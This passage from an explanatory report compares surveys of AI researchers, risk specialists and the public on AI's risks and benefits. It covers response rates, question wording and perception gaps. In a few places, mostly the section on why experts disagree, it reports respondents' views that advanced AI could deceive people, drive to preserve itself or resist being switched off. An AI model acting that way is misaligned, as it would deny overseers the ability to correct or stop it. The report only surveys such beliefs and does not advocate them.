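The median stays at 5 percent or above. But if one non-respondent in six was a sceptic of this kind, the share falls just below half and the median drops below 5 percent, so the headline result could hold only if the boycott was modest.

Selection may also make survey results too optimistic, because people who think a technology will end badly are presumably less likely to spend their careers building it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The known imbalances in the AI Impacts survey don't all bias its results in the same direction. Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia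 also took part less often, but their median estimate of the probability of extinction was higher.

Strong self-selection can produce very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event began, they answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' first question. Their mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The altered wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are also a very unusual sample.

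Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the AI Impacts paper in October 2025 under the same title, but it covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures are poor evidence of what AI researchers think at the end of 2026.

### What worries researchers when nobody prompts them

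UCL's researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", then read the answers and sorted 3,718 of them by topic. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?: Our survey suggests not*, Karanam reports that malicious use came up in 10.6 percent of answers, misuse in 9.9 percent, misinformation in 8.8 percent and jobs in 7.1 percent. Existential risk ranked sixteenth at 3.4 percent, behind hype about AI at 5.1 percent.

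A researcher might see fabricated videos of politicians every week and also think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. She would write "misinformation" if a survey asked what worries her most, and "5 percent" if it asked for the probability of extinction. These answers are consistent, but the first would put her among the 97 percent who didn't mention existential risk in the UCL survey, and the second would match the median answer in the AI Impacts survey.

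An open question about experts' greatest worry measures which harm comes to mind first. That depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, but also on how recently the expert has read about it and whether it affects their own work. The answers also leave out experts' other worries. Asking for a probability has the opposite weakness, because people give a number even for harms they had never considered. A researcher who answers "5%" may mean only that the harm is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

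Answers about misinformation show how much a survey's format matters. Grace and colleagues' AI Impacts survey listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In UCL's survey, fewer than 9 percent brought it up. That low figure is weak evidence that researchers are relaxed about misinformation, and the same is true of the 3.4 percent as evidence that they dismiss extinction.

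The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. It used 50 topics, including separate ones for existential risk, advanced AI, disempowerment, and alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values). Together, these four account for at most 10.4 percent of answers, about the same as malicious use. The true share is probably a little lower because one answer could count under several topics. But misuse, overuse and uncritical use were separate topics too, and Karanam found that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned at least one of these or malicious use. The results still support her broader conclusion that researchers mostly think first of what people do with AI, and that only a minority think first of AI getting out of control.

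We know less about who answered. According to AI Impacts, the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4 percent, it is unclear how the people invited were chosen, and a fifth of the completed questionnaires were apparently excluded. AI Impacts runs the rival survey and is hardly neutral, but a 4 percent response rate leaves a lot of room for error. People eager to talk about AI's everyday harms have as much reason to respond as people who fear extinction.

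### The Delphi study of risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on the risks or governance of AI. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and through other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them (20 percent) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, and their response rate can't be calculated.

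The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. In September 2025, participants gave their ratings and could explain them in writing. In October, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written explanations, and could change their own ratings. The November round worked the same way. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

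The anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to whoever is most famous or talks most in a meeting. The repetition helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding, since someone who misread a definition can notice and correct the mistake. But the method cannot supply knowledge that no participant has. If all the experts share a mistaken assumption, three rounds of reading one another's reasons may only make them more confident in it.

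For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the five years to late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Under "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks. It was highest, at 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception, hacking or weapons design. That average fell to 12 percent when participants assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

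The 18 risks are not independent, so their separate probabilities are not enough to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and under weapons and cyberattacks. If each risk had a 10 percent chance, wrongly treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring a high one from their results.

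The 10 percent line is also meant as a convenient reference point, and some risks are too close to it to place confidently above or below. False information, for example, has an average of 12.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.9 to 18.1. Like a poll's margin of error, the interval covers sampling error, not the possibility that experts of this kind are wrong.

Recruiting risk specialists probably raised the estimates. People who already fear AI are more likely to choose a job in AI risk, and the most worried of them may be the most likely to volunteer for a study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this. They also had each participant rate only the risks they knew about, so the estimates for dangerous capabilities, for example, come from specialists in that area. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

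When all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the complete list, the order changed. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth, although it had ranked only twentieth on severity, as rated by specialists in that area. So specialists don't always rate their own subject higher than outsiders do. But part of the change may come from the difference between the two questions.

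Specialists are still worth asking, because judging whether AI could help someone build a weapon takes knowledge that most machine-learning researchers lack. Specialists may be worried because of what they have learned, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried, and a single survey cannot show which. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. This is a reason to treat 21.5 percent as a measure of informed concern rather than a forecast.

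### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' P(doom), slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent answered. Of the 111 respondents, two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

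The experts' opinions fell into two loose clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they wanted its builders to take more time. This partly explains why extinction estimates vary so widely. Two researchers who agree on everything about today's systems can still give estimates of 0 and 50 percent because they expect different kinds of future systems.

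The clusters overlap a good deal, though. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as not being switched off, because these are useful for almost any goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.

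People who knew ideas from AI safety research were more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some people are sceptical about AI risk because they don't know this research.

That is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Only about 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15 percent who trusted the off switch were about four people. The sample also included ten or so safety researchers, who know the terms because of their work and are far more worried than the other respondents. On a scale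 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. This group could produce much of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. In a small experiment, Field asked respondents to rate the same statements before and after reading a short passage chosen at random. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the data were too weak to show that any passage had an effect. Respondents read for only five minutes, so this doesn't refute Field's explanation, but it gives no reason to expect that teaching sceptics the vocabulary would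 change their minds.

The gap between safety researchers and academics also helps readers interpret the Delphi study. It suggests that panels of risk specialists and of ordinary machine-learning researchers could answer the same question very differently, even though journalists would call both groups "AI experts".

### A checklist for expert surveys

1. Who was on the list? The *sampling frame* decides which opinions a survey can find. When the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, their top concerns included job disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them, according to CFR (2026). A survey that does not describe its frame tells us only about the people who answered it.

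2. Who didn't answer? Response rates were 15 percent for AI Impacts, 4 percent for UCL, 20 percent for the traceable part of the Delphi panel and 10 percent for Field. None is high enough to ignore the people who are missing. It helps if the invitation hid the topic and if the organisers compared respondents with non-respondents.

3. Did respondents choose their own words? An open question shows what is on people's minds, while a prompted one shows what they will say about a subject that somebody else has raised. A low figure from an open question doesn't mean that people reject the idea.

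4. By when, and on what assumptions? The Delphi panel looked five years ahead, and AI Impacts' main extinction question had no deadline. Adding a limit of 100 years lowered the mean only from 16.2 to 14.4 percent. Some estimates also depend on a scenario, such as business as usual. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), many of the questions asked forecasters to suppose a particular pace of AI progress.

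5. How bad does it have to be? A $100 billion loss is a catastrophe in the Delphi study, but it is nowhere near the extinction or permanent disempowerment in AI Impacts' questions. The panel's 21.5 percent and the researchers' 5 percent are estimates of different events, and neither can confirm or refute the other.

6. Is the figure a mean or a median? Saeri and colleagues report mean probabilities, which a few very high answers can pull up. If someone insists on comparing their results with the AI Impacts survey, the figure to use is its mean of 16.2 percent and not its median of 5.

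## How to compare experts with the public

Quinnipiac's finding that 73 percent of Americans are concerned about human survival can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts researchers' median estimate of 5 percent. The surveys were three years apart, and Quinnipiac asked about concern while AI Impacts asked for a probability, so the two groups might hold the same views despite the gap between the figures.

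A *perception gap* is the difference between expert and public answers to the same question. To measure one, researchers have to ask both groups the same question, with the same answer options, at about the same time. Four recent surveys come close to this. In all four, experts were more hopeful about AI than the public, but on particular harms, including job loss, the gap sometimes disappears or reverses.

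### Pew's paired survey of 2024

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. The adults belonged to Pew's randomly recruited panel and answered in August 2024. To find the experts, the team listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Between mid-August and the end of October, it surveyed those who lived in the United States. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering, so the list was broader than the one AI Impacts used. The expert results represent only those who replied.

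Fifty-six percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-six percent of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, compared with 24 percent of the public. Forty-three percent of the public expected personal harm, and a third were unsure.

In Pew's surveys, experts and the public differed much more on general questions about AI than on questions about particular harms. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam about the surveys, described the gap between the public and AI insiders as "night and day", which is fair for the general questions. But 70 percent of experts and 66 percent of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 percent of each group were that concerned about biased decisions. The public was more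 worried about impersonation and the misuse of personal data, but most experts were highly concerned about both.

The two groups also had similar views about how AI should be controlled. Fifty-seven percent of experts and 55 percent of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and both groups worried more about too little government regulation than too much. Fifty-five percent of experts and 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. According to Pew Research Center, confidence in companies differed more among experts than between experts and the public. Sixty percent of experts at universities lacked confidence, compared with 39 percent of those at companies.

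Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to have a positive effect on elections. Optimism was equally rare in both groups, but this doesn't mean they were equally worried, because the other nine-tenths include people who expected a mixed effect and people who weren't sure.

### Two different questions about jobs

Pew's results on work are easy to misreport because the gap between experts and the public depends on the question. Seventy-three percent of experts and 23 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on "how people do their jobs", a gap of 50 points. When asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs, 39 percent of experts and 64 percent of the public said yes, a gap of 25 points.

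A radiologist might expect AI to make her work faster and more accurate, and also expect hospitals to employ fewer radiologists. Some of the experts must have held both views, because 73 percent held the first and 39 percent the second, which adds up to more than 100. *A 50-Point Gap*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, takes its title from the larger gap, but a hurried reader could easily think the title refers to unemployment. The article also calls the respondents "industry experts", though Pew's list included university researchers. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, gives the gap on jobs as 30 percent, which doesn't match the gap on either of Pew's questions.

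The gap also varies by occupation. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62 percent expecting fewer jobs, compared with 33 percent of the public. The public was more likely than experts to expect job losses for musicians, teachers and doctors.

### How much of the gap is a gap between men and women?

Among Pew's experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the country. Among the public, 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women did. The gap between experts and the public is 41 points among men and 24 points among women.

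Since the overall figure for experts was 56 percent, about three-quarters of them must have been men:

0.74 × 63 + 0.26 × 36 = 56

If women had made up half the experts and had answered as these women did, the figure would have been about 50 percent, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33. So the shortage of women explains a small part of the gap. Experts also differ from the public in education and income, so a stricter comparison would match the groups on those too.

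### Has anyone repeated the expert half?

Pew has kept polling the public, whose answers have hardly changed. In August 2024, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 11 percent were more excited than concerned. In June 2026, the figures were 52 and 9 percent.

Pew does not seem to have surveyed experts again since 2024. Rossi reported in April that the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index still relied on the 2024 survey. Articles that compare experts with the public "in 2026" may therefore describe what experts thought in the autumn of 2024. In that survey, 47 percent of experts were more excited than concerned, and 15 percent were more concerned than excited. Some of them have probably changed their minds since, but Pew's data can't show how many, or in which direction.

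### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

Pew mostly reported how many people gave each answer. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, studied how people arrive at an overall judgement of AI. They recruited 1,354 members of the German public through a survey company and kept 1,100 after removing careless and incomplete responses. (The abstract gives 1,110, apparently by mistake.) The experts were 119 academics, most of them in Germany. The team found them through its own contacts, recent publications and conference programmes, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on.

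Each participant read 15 short statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do or be within ten years, such as "AI destroys many jobs" or "AI is humorous". They rated every statement on four scales:

- how likely it was to happen within ten years
- how risky it would be for them personally
- how useful it would be
- how positive or negative it would be overall, which the study calls its *value*

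Answers on a fifth scale, for risk to society, were nearly the same as those for personal risk, so Brauner and colleagues dropped it from the analysis. Each scale had six points and no middle answer. They converted the answers to numbers from −100 to +100, so one step on the scale equals 40. They print the results with percent signs, but a likelihood of 25 means that the average answer was a little over half a step above the middle of the scale, not that the probability is 25 percent.

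| Scenario | Likelihood (experts / public) | Benefit (experts / public) | Personal risk (experts / public) | Value (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 71 | 25.2 / 12.7 | 15.3 / −5.2 | 19.3 / 34.7 | −4.0 / −19.7 |
| AI supervises our private life | 61.1 / 55.6 | −3.7 / −27.6 | 64.7 / 67.1 | −66.7 / −50.6 |
| AI decides on medical treatments | 47.4 / 29.7 | 55.1 / 5.8 | 12.8 / 45.9 | 38.5 / −15.1 |
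| AI prefers certain groups of people | 66.7 / 13.0 | −47.8 / −21.2 | 62.3 / 38.2 | −59.4 / −32.5 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 56.5 / 45.7 | 13.0 / −13.6 | 46.4 / 48.7 | 2.9 / −33.5 |
| AI creates many jobs | 16.0 / −30.5 | 60.0 / 2.0 | −21.3 / 29.0 | 44.0 / −4.9 |

On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. The 15.4-point gap in perceived risk is about two-fifths of one step. The groups agreed closely that AI supervision of private life is likely and risky. But on balance, the experts welcomed AI that decides on medical treatments, while the public did not.

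The two rows about jobs help explain Pew's results. German academics rated the chance that AI would destroy many jobs at least as high as the public did, and rated the risk to themselves about the same. But they also thought AI would probably create many jobs, which the public doubted. Pew's question about "fewer jobs" is about the net effect, so experts can accept that AI will destroy many jobs and still answer no.

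### Do experts weigh risk differently?

Brauner and colleagues then used *linear regression*, a method that finds the weighted sum of some quantities that best predicts another quantity. Here it predicts the value a person gives to AI from that person's average ratings of risk and benefit. With all ratings on a scale from −1 to +1, the results were:

Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

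Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Benefit counted 3.2 times as much as risk among the experts and about twice as much among the public. The equations account for 55 percent of the variation in value among experts and 82 percent among the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does, and they present this as a second kind of disagreement, in addition to how much risk and benefit each group sees.

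The second kind turns out to matter very little for the overall gap. Suppose that experts kept their own weights but saw as much risk (0.347) and as little benefit (−0.052) as the public:

−0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) = −0.201

The public's actual average was −0.197. Experts who saw AI's risks and benefits as the public does would therefore judge AI just as harshly, even though they weigh the two differently. Nearly all of the gap in value comes from how the two groups rate risk and benefit.

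The difference in weights also depends partly on the unit of analysis. An appendix to the study repeats the regression with scenarios instead of people as the unit, to see what makes one scenario more popular than another. In that regression, the weights for risk are almost identical, at −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public, but benefit still has a somewhat larger weight for experts.

### Problems with the German averages

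The averages over all 71 scenarios depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. The list mixes harms with things that most people would welcome, and some of the largest gaps between expert and public risk ratings are for the welcome ones. The public saw personal risk in AI creating many jobs (29.0) and in AI helping people to have better relationships (32.5), while the experts' ratings for both were below zero. Perhaps the public was expressing general unease about AI rather than judging each statement. Brauner and colleagues accept that such quick ratings capture feelings more than careful thought.

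Experts rated many of the plainly harmful scenarios at least as risky as the public did. Experts gave criminal misuse of AI a risk rating of 77.8, while the public gave it 68.4. For AI that writes news independently, the ratings were 70.2 and 50.3. A list with more such scenarios would have produced a smaller average gap, or none.

Some of the public's ratings are hard to take at face value. They gave "AI destroys humanity" an average value of −43.4, slightly less negative than the −45.5 they gave AI making hiring and firing decisions. The experts gave it −80.8. Experts' ratings vary more from one scenario to the next, which Brauner and colleagues suggest reflects more differentiated views. Alternatively, some members of the public, who were paid about one euro each, may have answered without much thought, which would pull all the public's averages towards zero.

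Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each one, compared with about 230 members of the public. Because individual answers varied widely, a gap between the two groups on a single scenario has to reach roughly 26 points to stand out from sampling noise. The gaps in risk, benefit and value for medical treatments are large enough, and so is the 54-point gap in ratings of how likely AI is to favour certain groups, but many of the smaller gaps are not.

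The experts also answered in English and the public in German, whereas ideally both groups would answer the same question. But the study is good evidence that the two groups rank the scenarios alike. The correlation between their ratings of value was 0.855, where 1 would mean the experts' ratings rise exactly in step with the public's.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Conference authors and academics are not the people who build the most capable AI systems. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel between 11 and 23 August 2026. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments that month.

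In one set of questions, people judged when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. The tasks ranged from everyday emails to a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The staff and the public had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public.

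The public could answer "don't know", while the staff could only skip a question. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left them out. This can't explain the whole gap between the public and the staff on whether to expect a Nobel-level discovery. If 21 percent of the public didn't know, the 39 percent who expected one were only 31 percent of everyone asked. Even if all the undecided people had said yes, the total would have been 52 percent, far below the staff's 91 percent. When Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in late September, the share of the public expecting such a discovery had risen from 39 to 44 percent.

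The groups differed just as much about their own work. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current job by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Part of this difference may reflect what each group does with AI now. Among those who used AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public said it cut the time a task takes to a quarter or less.

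Sacher and colleagues found that, among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The strength of this link was very similar in the two groups. They therefore seem to share the rough view that more automation means fewer people in work, though they disagree about how much automation is coming.

If so, the staff should expect more unemployment than the public does. DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026) reports that the staff forecast a US unemployment rate of more than 12 percent in 2030, while the public forecast 8 percent. The article is an automatically generated news brief, so the exact numbers need some caution, but the direction fits the shared link. Pew found the reverse, with experts less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs.

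The same employees also expect AI to do a lot of good. When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent for the public. A survey that asked Anthropic's staff only for a net judgement would not show that they expect both more growth and more people out of work.

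Employees of an AI company are an unusual group of experts because they have a financial interest in AI's success, and because people who doubt that AI will matter much are unlikely to work there. These are reasons to discount their forecasts of what AI will be able to do. They are weaker reasons to discount the forecast of unemployment, because that forecast is bad publicity for AI.

### A small survey with a gloomy public

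For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 people who work on AI in universities and companies and 212 members of the public in 2025. AI's present effect on society was negative according to 83 percent of the public and 46 percent of the practitioners. Fifty-six percent of the public saw no net benefit in any of the listed areas, which included health care, research and education, compared with 21 percent of the practitioners.

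These percentages can't be generalized much beyond the people who answered, because Loakman and Lin used a *convenience sample*, meaning whoever was easy to reach. They wrote to university email lists, approached contacts in industry, and posted on social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in one another's surveys. The questionnaire was only in English, most respondents were European, and 30 percent of the "public" worked in technology. None of the 2026 American polls with a random sample found close to 83 percent with a negative view. Among those in the earlier table, the highest figure was ABC's 57 percent.

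Pew invited the members of its standing panel at random, whereas Reddit users who click on a survey about AI select themselves. Loakman and Lin still criticise Pew for surveying a panel, which they say causes substantial response bias.

Even a random sample of 76 practitioners would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The difference between the practitioners' views of the future (51 percent negative) and the present (46 percent) is well within that margin. The gap between 83 and 46 percent is too large to be sampling noise, and it has the same direction as the gap in Pew's much better sample. A more useful result, because it depends less on respondents' overall mood, is that both groups were most negative about AI's effect on the reliability of information. This fits the near-agreement Pew found on inaccurate information.

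### Where experts worry less, equally or more

The table sorts the results by type of harm. Percentages are shares of people, except for unemployment rates and probabilities. Numbers with a plus or minus sign are average ratings on the German scale from −100 to +100. "About equal" means a gap of less than 26 points on that scale, and "no data" means the survey had no matching group.

| Harm | Measure | Experts | Public | Experts' worry compared with the public's | Source |
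|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss in general | Extremely or very concerned | 25% | 56% | Less | McClain and colleagues |
| Job loss among truck drivers | Expect fewer jobs | 62% | 33% | More | McClain and colleagues |
| Destruction of many jobs | Likelihood | +56.5 | +45.7 | About equal | Brauner and colleagues |
| Unemployment in 2030 | Expected US rate | over 12% | 8% | More (Anthropic staff) | DoNews |
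| Less connection between people | Extremely or very concerned | 37% | 57% | Less | Pew Research Center |
| Inaccurate information | Extremely or very concerned | 70% | 66% | About equal | Pew Research Center |
| Biased decisions | Extremely or very concerned | 55% | 55% | Equal | Pew Research Center |
| AI that favours certain groups | Likelihood | +66.7 | +13.0 | More | Brauner and colleagues |
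| Supervision of private life | Personal risk | +64.7 | +67.1 | About equal | Brauner and colleagues |
| Misuse by criminals | Personal risk | +77.8 | +68.4 | About equal | Brauner and colleagues |
| Self-driving cars | Personal risk | −11.1 | +36.1 | Less | Brauner and colleagues |
| Loss of human control over AI | Likelihood | −24.2 | +18.1 | Less | Brauner and colleagues |
| Destruction of humanity | Likelihood | −76.0 | −19.8 | Less | Brauner and colleagues |
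| Dependence on AI for thinking | Worried | no data | 56% | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Catastrophe through dangerous capabilities | Average probability by late 2030 | 21.5% | no data | Unknown | Saeri and colleagues |

The four rows about jobs give conflicting results on whether experts are more or less relaxed than the public. The experts are conference authors in 2024, German academics, and the staff of one AI company in 2026, and each row uses a different question. Any general claim about how experts and the public compare on jobs therefore depends on which row is chosen.

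The wording also matters in questions about bias. Pew's experts and the public were equally concerned about it, but the German academics thought it far more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups. The public may worry about bias without being sure it will happen.

In the table, experts thought loss of control and the destruction of humanity were much less likely than the public did. This doesn't settle whether the public overestimates the risk of extinction, because the expert figures come from only about 25 academics per scenario and cover only ten years. The risk specialists in the Delphi study gave much higher estimates for catastrophes, though for less severe ones, and that study had no public sample. A matched comparison on catastrophe would need to include specialists, ordinary AI researchers and the public, and to define the event in the same words for all of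 them.

The monthly surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) come closest to that design. They collect numerical forecasts from leading AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts, from people with a record of accurate forecasting, and from the general public. Repeating such questions could also show whether experts and the public revise their forecasts in similar ways in response to news, which a single survey such as Pew's cannot show.

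## Why experts and the public judge differently

Experts expect more good from AI than the public does, but in Pew's surveys the two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information and biased decisions. Any explanation of this gap has to fit both findings, and five explanations are common. The public may know too little about AI. They may also react to qualities of a risk that experts leave out of their assessments. People may care about who gains and who loses. Experts may view AI more favorably because they make a living from it. The public may distrust the institutions in charge.

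### The gap is mostly about benefits

University College London's survey of AI researchers shows the same pattern as Pew's. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team invited 99,516 people in June and July 2024, picked at random from those who had written AI papers in an online repository. People started 7,595 questionnaires, and the team kept 4,260 for analysis. The paper's response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started, while the 4 percent that AI Impacts gives matches the number kept.

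Some of the questions came from 2023 polls of the British public. Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, but 36 percent of the public did. When choosing possible negative effects from a list, however, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries, but the team found no substantial differences between British researchers and the rest.

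Brauner and colleagues note that for most technologies, people who see more benefit also see less risk. But AI researchers often see a lot of both. In Bao, Calice and Brossard's survey of 2,352 AI scientists, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41 percent saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. The German experts rated the average scenario as less risky than the public did, but not the plainly harmful scenarios. Explaining only why the public is afraid therefore leaves much of the gap unexplained.

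### Does ignorance make people afraid?

Scientists and officials have often blamed mistrust of new technologies on a lack of knowledge, an explanation critics call the *deficit model*. If it were right, people who know more about AI would worry less, the best-informed members of the public would judge AI much as experts do, and teaching people about AI would ease their worries.

Pew's Eileen Yam told Wiblin that films have primed many people who know little about how AI works. She said a notable share of those who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But most people's main concerns were less like film plots. One teacher, for example, feared that AI was taking over children's curiosity and problem-solving.

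Most of the other evidence goes against the deficit model. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned than those who knew hardly anything. Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used cross-country data and six further studies to show that people who understand AI less are typically more open to using it. The researchers think this is because AI seems more magical to these people, who feel awe when a machine does something that seems to need a human mind. If that is right, explaining how AI works could make it less popular, as the researchers warn companies.

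People can also overlook a risk because they don't know the relevant facts. Someone who doesn't know where training data comes from, for example, is unlikely to worry about it. A survey of 960 Americans in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that people can be good at using AI tools and still be unaware of potentially harmful ways companies develop them.

New information can raise people's estimates of AI risk. At the Harvard event on AI and extinction, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less, which would be expected if the others were learning something, but a persuasive speaker could have the same effect.

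Knowledge doesn't make experts agree with one another either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) to almost 100 percent (the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is about 50 percent, although he and LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on the same methods. A lack of knowledge might still explain why the public sees fewer benefits, since researchers hear about useful applications early, but it doesn't explain the public's worry well.

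### Dread, novelty and control

In the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began to study what people mean when they call something risky. Their *psychometric* approach measures perceived risk with rating scales. *Rating the Risks* describes a study in which four groups rated 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Three of the groups were lay people (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of a business and professional club), and the fourth was risk experts.

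The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest activity, while the experts thought it much less risky. The experts' ratings closely followed the best available estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts and 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups, according to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. Squaring these correlations shows that yearly deaths accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings and 25 to 38 percent of the variation in the lay groups'.

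Participants also rated each activity on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is, and how much dread it arouses. All four groups gave similar answers, and even the experts put nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. The risk ratings of the League members and the students could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, lethality and their own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. But the experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, so they did not count nuclear power's bad qualities when they judged how risky it was.

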